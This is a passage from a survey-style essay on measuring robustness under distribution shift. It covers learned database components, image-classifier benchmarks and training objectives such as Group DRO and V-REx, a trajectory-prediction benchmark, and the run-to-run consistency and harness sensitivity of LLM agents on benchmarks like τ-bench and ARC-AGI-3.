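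Zhang and colleagues write that if even 1% of SCOPE jobs regressed, the resulting complaints could overwhelm the product team. QO-Advisor may come close to that rate. If it changes 5% of jobs and 20% of those take longer, 1% of all jobs are slower. Many of these slowdowns would be too small for a customer to notice, so a useful count of regressions should exclude slowdowns below a minimum size and allow for noise.

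### Successes without a control group

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that built the systems, and they have little reason to publish the details when they remove a learned component. Tan lists learned indexes, memory allocators, caches and schedulers that have been deployed, but such a list cannot show how many attempts failed. Gohil and colleagues published a failure, a large error on Amber, but they found it by testing the models, not in a deployed system.

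Published gains are also often best-case figures. Kraska reports that a learned index improved throughput in Google's Bigtable storage system by up to a factor of two, mainly because the smaller index saved a disk read. Because that figure is a maximum, most workloads could have gained little or nothing.

An operator has to run a deployed component alongside the baseline on comparable requests to measure its effect, because in a before-and-after comparison the workload may have changed too. Microsoft's paired test runs avoid this problem, but they cover only jobs that passed the earlier steps. Maas mentions controlled pilots of the virtual-machine scheduler. These are hard to run within one cluster because both groups of virtual machines compete for the same hosts, so a bad placement in one group can affect the other. Using separate clusters avoids the interference, but then the sample size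 is the number of clusters, however many requests each one handles.

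## Controlled tests of prediction models under shifted data

Prediction models are easier to compare fairly than schedulers in a live cluster, because researchers can run every model on the same stored examples and no run affects another. The score is usually accuracy, the share of examples that a model labels correctly. Most of the best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2023. Their accuracy figures are outdated because current image classifiers are much better, but researchers still build on the measures used in those experiments.

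### Worst-group accuracy

For a prediction model, the group of examples on which it is least accurate corresponds to the slowest workload. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In some, the test environments are absent from the training data, as when a model must find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. In others, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. The reweighting guarantees discussed earlier cover only a change in proportions.

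The score depends on what users of each model need. For satellite images, it is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions. For product reviews, it is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which the model meets or exceeds for nine in ten reviewers. The next table gives results for ordinary training, in percent.

| Task | Score under shift | Comparison score | Under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
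| Detect toxic comments | Worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Average, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Predict star ratings from reviews | 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Find wheat heads in photographs | Average, new countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |

These drops don't show how harmful shifts usually are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out several in which a real shift made little difference, including a dataset of Yelp reviews by new users.

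For comments and reviews, the comparison score is the average over all examples, which can exaggerate the effect of the shift. For comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female or Muslim, Koh and colleagues measured the share of toxic comments that the model catches and the share of harmless ones that it lets through. They reported the lowest of these 16 rates as the worst-group score. Suppose one comment in ten is toxic, and a model catches 56% of toxic comments and lets through 96% of harmless ones, whichever identity they mention. Its average accuracy is 92% and its worst-group score is 56%, even though identity makes no difference.

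Small groups also widen the gap. If a model had the same true accuracy of 72% for every reviewer and the test contained 100 reviews from each, chance alone would put the 10th-percentile accuracy about 6 points below the average.

The wheat result is easier to interpret because Koh and colleagues also trained a second model on a mixture that included photographs from the test countries, then tested both models under the new conditions. Without that comparison, a low score in a new country might only mean that the photographs are difficult, since wheat grows more densely in some regions and the heads are harder for any model to tell apart. The second model scored 63.3%, so most of the 13.7-point difference comes from what was missing in the first model's training. This is the Dagstuhl group's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic variability, but making it requires labelled examples from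 the new environment. For the tissue slides, the comparison score was measured on slides from the training hospitals, so some of that gap may reflect a difference in difficulty. The tissue score under shift also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs.

### Accuracy as conditions get worse

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set of damaged photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. Each comes at five levels of severity, which provide the ordered conditions for a degradation curve. The networks train only on undamaged images.

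Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To make the corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of a baseline, the older network AlexNet. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate at severity s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much the two networks lose. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80% and a newer network's from 23.9% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 0.78, but its relative corruption error is 1.04, because it lost 38.1 points and AlexNet lost 36.5.

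The next table gives averages over all 15 corruptions, in percent.

| Network | Error on clean images | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 was much more accurate than AlexNet on damaged images, but only because it was already more accurate on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs. The later DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt networks improved both accuracy on damaged images and robustness. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on damaged ones, so accuracy on clean images did not fully determine robustness.

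Adding up the error rates at the five severities hides how error changes with severity. A network with error rates of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% gets the same corruption error as one with 30% at the first four levels and 80% at the fifth. The second network has a performance cliff, which an evaluator can see only in the results for each severity.

### Where the comparison with databases breaks down

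A learned index that predicts the wrong position searches a little longer and still returns the right record, because it can compare each key it reads with the requested key. A classifier has no such check on its labels, and its mistakes are also harder to notice. A database operator can see that a query is slow as it runs, but a hospital learns that a model has missed a tumour only when someone examines the slide. Measuring a classifier's accuracy after a shift therefore requires new labels.

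The best attainable score is often unknown. Researchers can calculate the ideal plan for a query with a few uncertain selectivities, but nobody can calculate the highest accuracy that any model could reach on photographs from a new camera. Training a model on examples from the new environment, as in the wheat test, gives only a lower bound on the best score. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem by using test sets whose labels people had carefully reviewed. It cites an experiment in which people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, as on the original. A perfect classifier would therefore lose little or no accuracy on it, but few tasks allow such a check.

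A prediction model may also have no safe baseline to fall back on. A query optimizer can return to its conventional rules, but AlexNet, whose error rates serve as a divisor for those of other models, gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and is too inaccurate to replace them. A hospital could send uncertain slides to a pathologist, which turns possible errors into delays and extra work, but it would still need a reliable way to tell which slides are uncertain.

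Another difficulty is that ratios of accuracy and ratios of error rate can rank models differently, whereas the slowdown was the same whether an evaluator measured throughput or time. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% and another's from 50% to 40%. The first keeps 95% of its accuracy and the second only 80%, so the first looks more robust. But the first model's error rate has doubled, while the second's has risen by only a fifth. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, remove the ambiguity because swapping accuracy and error only changes the sign. On this scale the first model drops by 0.75 and the second by 0.41. The log-odds scale may still not match the harm that users suffer.

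### Effective and relative robustness

In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first model more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14. If each test set has equal weight, the standard deviation of accuracy is 2.5 points for the first model and 7 for the second.

The second model is still more accurate on both test sets, so its average accuracy is higher for any mix of the two. An operator who expects only these conditions should choose it. The first model could be the better choice only under shifts larger than the one tested. If a shift twice as large caused twice the drop in accuracy, the first model would fall to 70% and the second to 62%.

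Comparing drops directly is unfair to good models, which have more to lose. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts. They take a set of standard models, plot accuracy under shift against ordinary accuracy, and fit a straight line on the log-odds scale. If β(x) is the accuracy under shift that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x, then

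effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

Suppose the shift lowers the log-odds of standard models by 0.6. The line then predicts 68.7% for the first model and 83.2% for the second, so their effective robustness is +6.3 and −7.2 points.

Relative robustness is a model's accuracy under shift after a change, such as a new training method, minus its accuracy under shift before the change. If the first model were a modified version of the second, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. A useful change needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, because a method can raise effective robustness merely by lowering ordinary accuracy more than accuracy under shift.

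Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on the standard test set closely predicted accuracy under natural shifts. A straight line relating the two explained a share of the variance equal to 1.00 (rounded) for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. Most methods meant to add robustness left models close to this line.

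The main exceptions had trained on far more data, and the best of them had an effective robustness of only about 2 points. More data did not always help, since one network that trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line. Shrinking the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32 lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, so the quantity of data alone probably doesn't explain the exceptions.

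Another exception shows why both measures are needed. In one test, a model had to label an object correctly in the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Models trained on images with small, deliberately misleading changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points. The training had lowered their accuracy so much that the unmodified models did better even on the worst frames.

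The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy also fails to hold when researchers select test images by their effect on a particular model. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A test suite built from one system's failures can therefore look extremely hard and then become easy within a generation of models.

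Robustness to artificial image corruptions poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Across the nonstandard models, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a corruption benchmark such as ImageNet-C alone to predict how a classifier will handle photographs from another source.

### Training for even performance

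If evaluators judge a model by its worst group or its spread, engineers can train for those measures directly. Let R₁, …, Rₘ be a model's risks, meaning its average losses in m training environments. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Three alternatives minimize something else:

- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization): the largest Rₑ
- V-REx (variance risk extrapolation): Σ Rₑ + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)
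- Quantile risk minimization: the α-quantile of the risks, so that the model does at least this well in a share α of environments

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed V-REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* and tested it on coloured digits. In this task, colour predicts the label better than shape during training but is misleading in testing.

A simplified version shows why the variance can matter. Suppose a rule based on colour gives the right label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while a rule based on shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. In a third environment, the colour rule is right only 10% of the time. With the error rate as the risk, the two rules compare as follows under each objective.

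| Objective | Colour rule | Shape rule | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in training | 0.15 | 0.25 | Colour |
| Worst error in training | 0.20 | 0.25 | Colour |
| V-REx with β = 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Shape |
| Error in the third environment | 0.90 | 0.25 | Shape |

Group DRO fails here because colour is a better predictor than shape even in the worse training environment. V-REx selects shape once β exceeds 80, which lowers average training accuracy by 10 points. The difference between the two training risks is a sign that the colour rule depends on something that varies.

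Krueger and colleagues derive this by letting the reweighting adversary also use negative weights, provided that the weights still add up to 1. For example, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on the two environments describe a hypothetical environment in which colour is right 1.5 × 80% − 0.5 × 90% = 75% of the time. Colour is then no more accurate than shape, and with more extreme weights it is less accurate. The method assumes that future shifts will continue in a direction visible in training.

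Variance penalizes good scores as well as bad ones, so training a model to reduce it can make the model worse when some environments are harder than others. Suppose the lowest possible error is 20% on blurred photographs and 5% on sharp ones. With β = 80, the V-REx objective is lowest when the error on sharp photographs rises to 17.5%, with no improvement on blurred ones. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a poor fit from noise in the data and may force equally bad predictions everywhere.

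Eastwood, Robey and colleagues proposed quantile risk minimization in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022). The method minimizes a quantile of the risks across environments, which lies between the average and the worst case, like the 10th percentile of reviewers in WILDS. An engineer who chooses α = 0.9 minimizes the 90th percentile and accepts that the risk may be higher in one environment in ten. With only five training environments, however, the data alone can't distinguish the 90th percentile of the risks from the maximum, so the engineer must make an assumption about their distribution.

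Koh and colleagues tried Group DRO on their ten datasets. On toxic comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average of 92.2%. It did not improve results on the other nine. For satellite images, accuracy in the worst region went from 32.3% to 30.8%, and for reviews, accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers went from 53.8% to 53.3%. Average accuracy sometimes fell substantially, as on microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches, where it dropped from 29.9% to 23.0%.

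### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark to compare, under equal tuning, methods for training models to handle shifted data. Taori and colleagues report that ordinary training did as well as or better than the eight alternatives. Equal tuning matters because a poorly tuned baseline makes new methods look better than they are, just as a poor B-tree does in tests of learned indexes.

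Tuning is also a weakness of the methods themselves. In the coloured-digit example, a model that relies on colour would score better on held-out data from the two training environments, so an engineer who tuned β on that data would set it to zero. Choosing a useful β requires examples from a shifted environment or prior knowledge that colour is unreliable.

One objection to DomainBed is that it tests only new environments, whereas Group DRO was designed for known groups whose proportions change. The toxic-comment result supports this objection, but Group DRO did not help on the satellite and review datasets, which include both groups on which models do poorly and new years or users. Koh and colleagues had a different reason for optimism. Their datasets have many more training environments than earlier ones, and future methods might exploit this.

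Another reply is that if a benchmark tests each kind of shift at only one strength, two methods that perform equally well at that strength can differ greatly at others. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that several more studies had found little benefit from most of these methods, then tests many of them over a range of strengths. The results partly support the reply, but they also show why it is hard to recommend any one method.

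### When the shift gets stronger

Li and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained networks on clean images and the first noise level, using ordinary training and more than 20 alternatives, including spectral decoupling. For each method, they chose the three of 20 models that did best at level 4 and tested them at levels 5 and 6. The table gives accuracy in percent for a small network and for the much larger ResNet-50.

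| Training | Small, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| V-REx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Group DRO | 74.0 | 50.3 | 29.9 | 82.4 | 53.1 | 30.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

With ordinary training, ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 97.4% at noise level 4, but nearly half of its labels are wrong at level 6. With spectral decoupling, its accuracy is almost the same at level 4 and 22 points higher at level 6. An operator who tested only ordinary training, and only up to level 4, might wrongly consider the noise problem solved.

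Some of the decline comes from selection. The researchers picked models for their level 4 scores, so those scores were partly luck that would not carry over to level 5. But luck can hardly explain drops of 13 to 30 points when the noise increased by only a quarter.

ResNet-50 has the gentler slope when measured by points of accuracy lost, but the steeper one when measured by the relative increase in errors. With ordinary training, it loses 13.4 points between levels 4 and 5, while the small network loses 30.1. Over the same interval, ResNet-50's error rate rises sixfold, from 2.6% to 16%, while the small network's slightly more than doubles. Applying the slope formula for running times to error rates gives about 8 for ResNet-50 and 4 for the small network.

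V-REx is 27 points better than ordinary training at level 5 on the small network and 52 points worse on ResNet-50. The effect of penalizing the difference between just two training environments evidently depends heavily on the network. Testing only one of these networks would have led to a confident but wrong general conclusion about V-REx.

Li and colleagues looked at which parts of the images the small networks used. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied on local details, which are very useful for identifying the digit until noise destroys them. Networks trained with the method that did best at the highest noise level relied more on the digit's overall shape. Both kinds were highly accurate on clean images.

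Training on strongly shifted data does not reliably help either. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled the noise levels in between. But models trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slight rotations than models trained only on upright digits. With artificially darkened photographs, training on the darkest images reduced accuracy on normal ones.

Large pre-trained models can be more robust to some shifts and less robust to others. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is far more accurate on several variants of ImageNet than other models with the same ordinary accuracy. This makes it a much larger exception to the pattern Taori and colleagues found than any of the models trained on extra data that led their ImageNetV2 results. Li and colleagues cite later research that attributes CLIP's advantage mainly to the diversity of its training data. But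 when Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's internal features to read clean digits, even the lowest level of noise put it more than 40 points further behind a network trained from scratch. They suspect that such noise was very rare in CLIP's training data. Rotation is more common in photographs, and the pre-trained models did only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch under mild rotation and much better under strong rotation.

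### Scoring quality and stability separately

Researchers still disagree about whether a poor but consistent model is robust. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define robustness in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* as consistency between training and test results, and they accept that a model with very poor scores on both can count as robust. System B in the earlier example would do well under this definition.

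Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, give each model two scores instead. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, tests models that predict where road users will move over the next few seconds, a task in automated driving. It needs no new data. The researchers took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes and held out 15% of them for testing in three different ways:

- BackgroundAgents: the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, whom the researchers remove for the test, which ideally should not change the predictions
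- EgoSafeShift: the scenes with the highest safety relevance for the automated vehicle
- Environments: the scenes with unusual road layouts

For comparison, the paper also splits the scenes at random. It scores each model on quality and stability, using five measures of error, such as the distance between the predicted and actual final positions. Both scores compare the model's error with a reference error. For quality, the reference is the error of a naive model that sees only the vehicle's own past movement. For stability, it is the tested model's own error under the random split. For each measure, the paper divides the reference error by the model's error, once on familiar scenes and once on held-out ones, and takes the square root of the product of the two ratios. Each score is the average of these results over the five measures.

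AutoBot, the smallest of the four main models, is an example of the calculation. On EgoSafeShift, its final position error is 2.76 metres on familiar scenes and 3.35 metres on held-out ones. Under the random split, the errors are 2.52 and 2.50 metres. Dividing these by the EgoSafeShift errors gives 0.91 and 0.75, so AutoBot's stability on this measure is √(0.91 × 0.75) = 0.83. The naive model's errors are about 11 metres, which gives AutoBot a quality of 3.7.

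The table shows averages over the three benchmarks and all five measures. Higher is better.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable and by far the least accurate. Navarro and colleagues observe that the stability and accuracy rankings are close to inverses, although a model could in principle lead on both. This apparent tradeoff between peak performance and robustness depends on one benchmark, Environments. There, the naive model made smaller errors than under the random split, on both familiar and held-out scenes, which gave it a stability of 1.19. Without Environments, MTR and Wayformer are the most stable and also have the two highest quality scores, and the rank correlation between quality and stability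 changes from −0.8 to +0.6.

One model's collision rate can rise more than another's under shift and still be lower. Navarro and colleagues count a collision when a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. On EgoSafeShift, AutoBot's rate rises by 45%, more than any other model's, but only from 2.2% to 3.2%. Wayformer's rises by 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%, and is higher than the naive model's on both parts of the split. On this measure, AutoBot would be the better choice for a planner that needs to avoid collisions, despite its poor stability and larger position errors.

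Stability scores can also change for reasons other than robustness. On BackgroundAgents, most models' collision rates fell by a third or more, which counts as improved stability. The rates probably fell because the test scenes contain fewer road users to collide with.

The benchmark is new, but the four main models have designs from 2021 to 2023, so their results don't establish how well the latest driving systems perform on shifted data. Choosing a reference also remains difficult. Navarro and colleagues considered a simple rule that assumes constant speed. It is easy to interpret, but so inaccurate that using it as the reference would make differences between good models less informative.

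The study trained each model once per split and attributes all the differences in results to the shifts. A single run can't support that conclusion, because retraining a model with a different random seed might change its scores by as much as some of the gaps in the table. Repeating the training on the random split would show how much a stability score varies when there is no shift.

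## Tests of language models and agents across conditions

A traffic model makes one kind of prediction, so a set of recorded scenes covers most of its workload. A general-purpose language model can do thousands of jobs, and users describe each job in their own words. If the model works as an agent, it also takes actions over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files or changing a booking. Software called a harness, or scaffold, assembles the text the model reads, carries out the actions it requests, and determines how much of the history it can still see.

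A workload for an agent consists of the task, the wording of the prompt, the harness, and the environment in which the agent acts. Any of these can change while the model stays the same, but most benchmarks vary only the task.

### The wording of the prompt

Older language models could be extremely sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning but different formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. Llama-2-70B-chat, from 2023, scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and 45 points more with its best. It had a higher average score than the smallest model in its family but a slightly larger standard deviation across prompts. The size of these gaps also depends on how many prompts the experimenters try.

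For newer models, the most useful evidence comes from tests of agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web research, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out those with known errors. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on the rewritten prompts divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

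Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has so few valid actions that a slight misreading rarely matters. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different search and make further errors.

The rewritten prompts are not always equivalent to the originals, though. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewrites asks for the population of Paris, which removes a reasoning step. A rewrite that lost a detail would make the task harder. The ratio therefore partly measures how closely the rewrites match the originals.

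*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and found that prompts with high scores also gave steadier results. These prompts tended to use the field's technical terms and to state explicitly what the model should do. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary. But the finding suggests that an evaluator who uses one carefully tuned prompt will see a higher score and less variation than ordinary users.

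### Success on all k attempts

An agent can also succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, even with an identical prompt. Suppose it solves task t with probability pₜ, and attempts are independent. Two measures describe its results over k attempts:

- All-k success, usually written pass^k: the average of pₜᵏ over the tasks
- Any-k success, usually written pass@k: the average of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ

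The evaluator must estimate these from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, the estimate of pₜᵏ is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten attempts, where the estimate for k = 8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. However, an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and one more success in the test would have raised the estimate to 20%. The formula is correct on average over many tasks, but it is very noisy for a single task when k is close to n.

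Two hypothetical agents each solve 60% of tasks on average. Agent D always solves the same 60% and always fails the rest. Agent E has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Four successes in a row | 60% | 13% |
| At least one success in four attempts | 60% | 97% |
| Variance across tasks | 0.24 | 0 |
| Average variance between attempts at the same task | 0 | 0.24 |

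Agent E has the same success rate on every task, but nobody can predict whether it will succeed on any one of them. The variance in success rate across tasks and the average variance between runs of the same task always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. At a given average, an agent with less variance across tasks is therefore less predictable on individual tasks. An evaluator who simply preferred low variance across workloads would choose E despite its unpredictability.

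D is easier to manage, because an operator who learns which tasks it fails can give those tasks to someone else. E is better if the user can recognise a correct result and easily try again, as a programmer with a good set of tests can. Retrying does not help if a failed attempt has already done harm, such as refunding the wrong customer.

The average of pₜ² is p² plus the variance of pₜ across tasks. An evaluator can therefore estimate that variance by subtracting the square of the average success rate from all-2 success, which excludes the noise between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that papers often report only the average success rate from a single run, which can't distinguish D from E.

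### How often current agents succeed every time

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund, updating an insurance claim or granting an employee access to an application. A program checked the company's database after each attempt and rejected the attempt if any change was wrong, missing or extra.

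Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, as E is, it would have solved about 0.03% of them on all 20 attempts. It therefore resembled D on nearly half of the tasks, and it succeeded about 36% of the time on the others.

Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%, only 15 points lower, but solved just 10.9% of the tasks every time. It failed another 10.7% every time and succeeded about half the time on the remaining 78%.

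The test itself causes some of this variation, because the simulated customer may reply differently each time, though real customers would vary too. Li and colleagues also report that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database. An operator might not notice these mistakes, just as they might not notice a classifier's wrong label.

In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when the benchmark required success on all three attempts instead of at least one.

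### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' reliability has improved less than their accuracy. They ran each original task five times. Their overall measure of reliability combines three scores: how consistent an agent is between runs, how well its stated confidence predicts success, and how robust it is to changed conditions. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models became better at estimating their average success rate, but consistency between runs improved little.

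The size of the lag depends on how the researchers define consistency. Their outcome consistency is the average of (2pₜ − 1)², which is 1 for D and 0.04 for E. An agent that fails every task also scores 1. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though its all-4 success rises from nearly zero to 6% and its users are clearly better off. Some of the lag could therefore come from weak agents that used to fail consistently and now succeed some of the time.

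Most models also scored near the maximum on two of the three robustness scores, one for faults, such as a search tool that stops responding, and one for changes of format, such as renamed fields in a database. The fault test was mild. It triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls but then allowed up to three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the environment cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

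Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly reliable, but they still favor measuring reliability separately because current agents are far from perfect. If an agent's average success rate is p, its chance of succeeding on all k attempts is at least 1 − k(1 − p), however its failures are distributed. The average alone therefore guarantees a 95% chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts only if it is at least 99.75%.

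### Changing the harness

The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. It contrasts such gaps with the 2-to-4-point improvements that papers present as meaningful advances between models.

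Some reported differences are too small to separate from noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the harness on 15 customer-service tasks shifted GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Noise from a single run was equivalent to two tasks.

Harnesses can also change the ranking of models. Suppose one model succeeds on 90% of tasks with harness X and 70% with harness Y, while another succeeds on 70% with X and 90% with Y. Both models average 80%, and so do both harnesses. An evaluator who used only X would report a 20-point lead for the first model, and one who used only Y would report the same lead for the second.

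*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The first estimate is imprecise, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58, but it doesn't overlap with the second interval, which starts at 0.63. Some harnesses changed which tasks an agent solved without raising its overall score.

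In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they divided each harness's score by the best harness's score, counting only attempts that ended normally. This ratio, ideally 100%, is the counterpart of slowdown relative to the best, and it likewise depends on which alternatives are compared. OpenCode ranked first overall, but the rankings varied across models and benchmarks.

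Better models might depend less on their harness, but the evidence is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% across six harnesses, while results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range covers just three harnesses, however, which makes a narrow range more likely. A test of a much newer model also gives evidence against the trend.

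### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The agent must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's model in two harnesses. The organization published both sets of results on the same day in September 2026. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations (compaction).

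The table gives the scores in percent for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different effort settings. At the same setting, the Provider Adapter scored 36 to 80 points higher. The standard deviation across the six settings was about 16 points with the Standard harness and 1 point with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% can't vary much. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

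OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official score understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also show a large effect.

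OpenAI trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness is a distribution shift for them, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to measuring their peak performance. ARC Prize now reports both, using the Standard harness to compare models and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its developer's features. For an operator, the most relevant results are those from the harness that most resembles its own.

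Comparisons between scores from different harnesses are misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best result was 62.7%.

### Robots and changes in the environment

The environment can differ from training before a task begins (a static shift) or change while the agent is working (a runtime shift). The benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) tests robot policies, the models that choose a robot's movements, under 22 static and 20 runtime shifts. It builds on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Both kinds of shift include moved objects, obstacles and different camera views.

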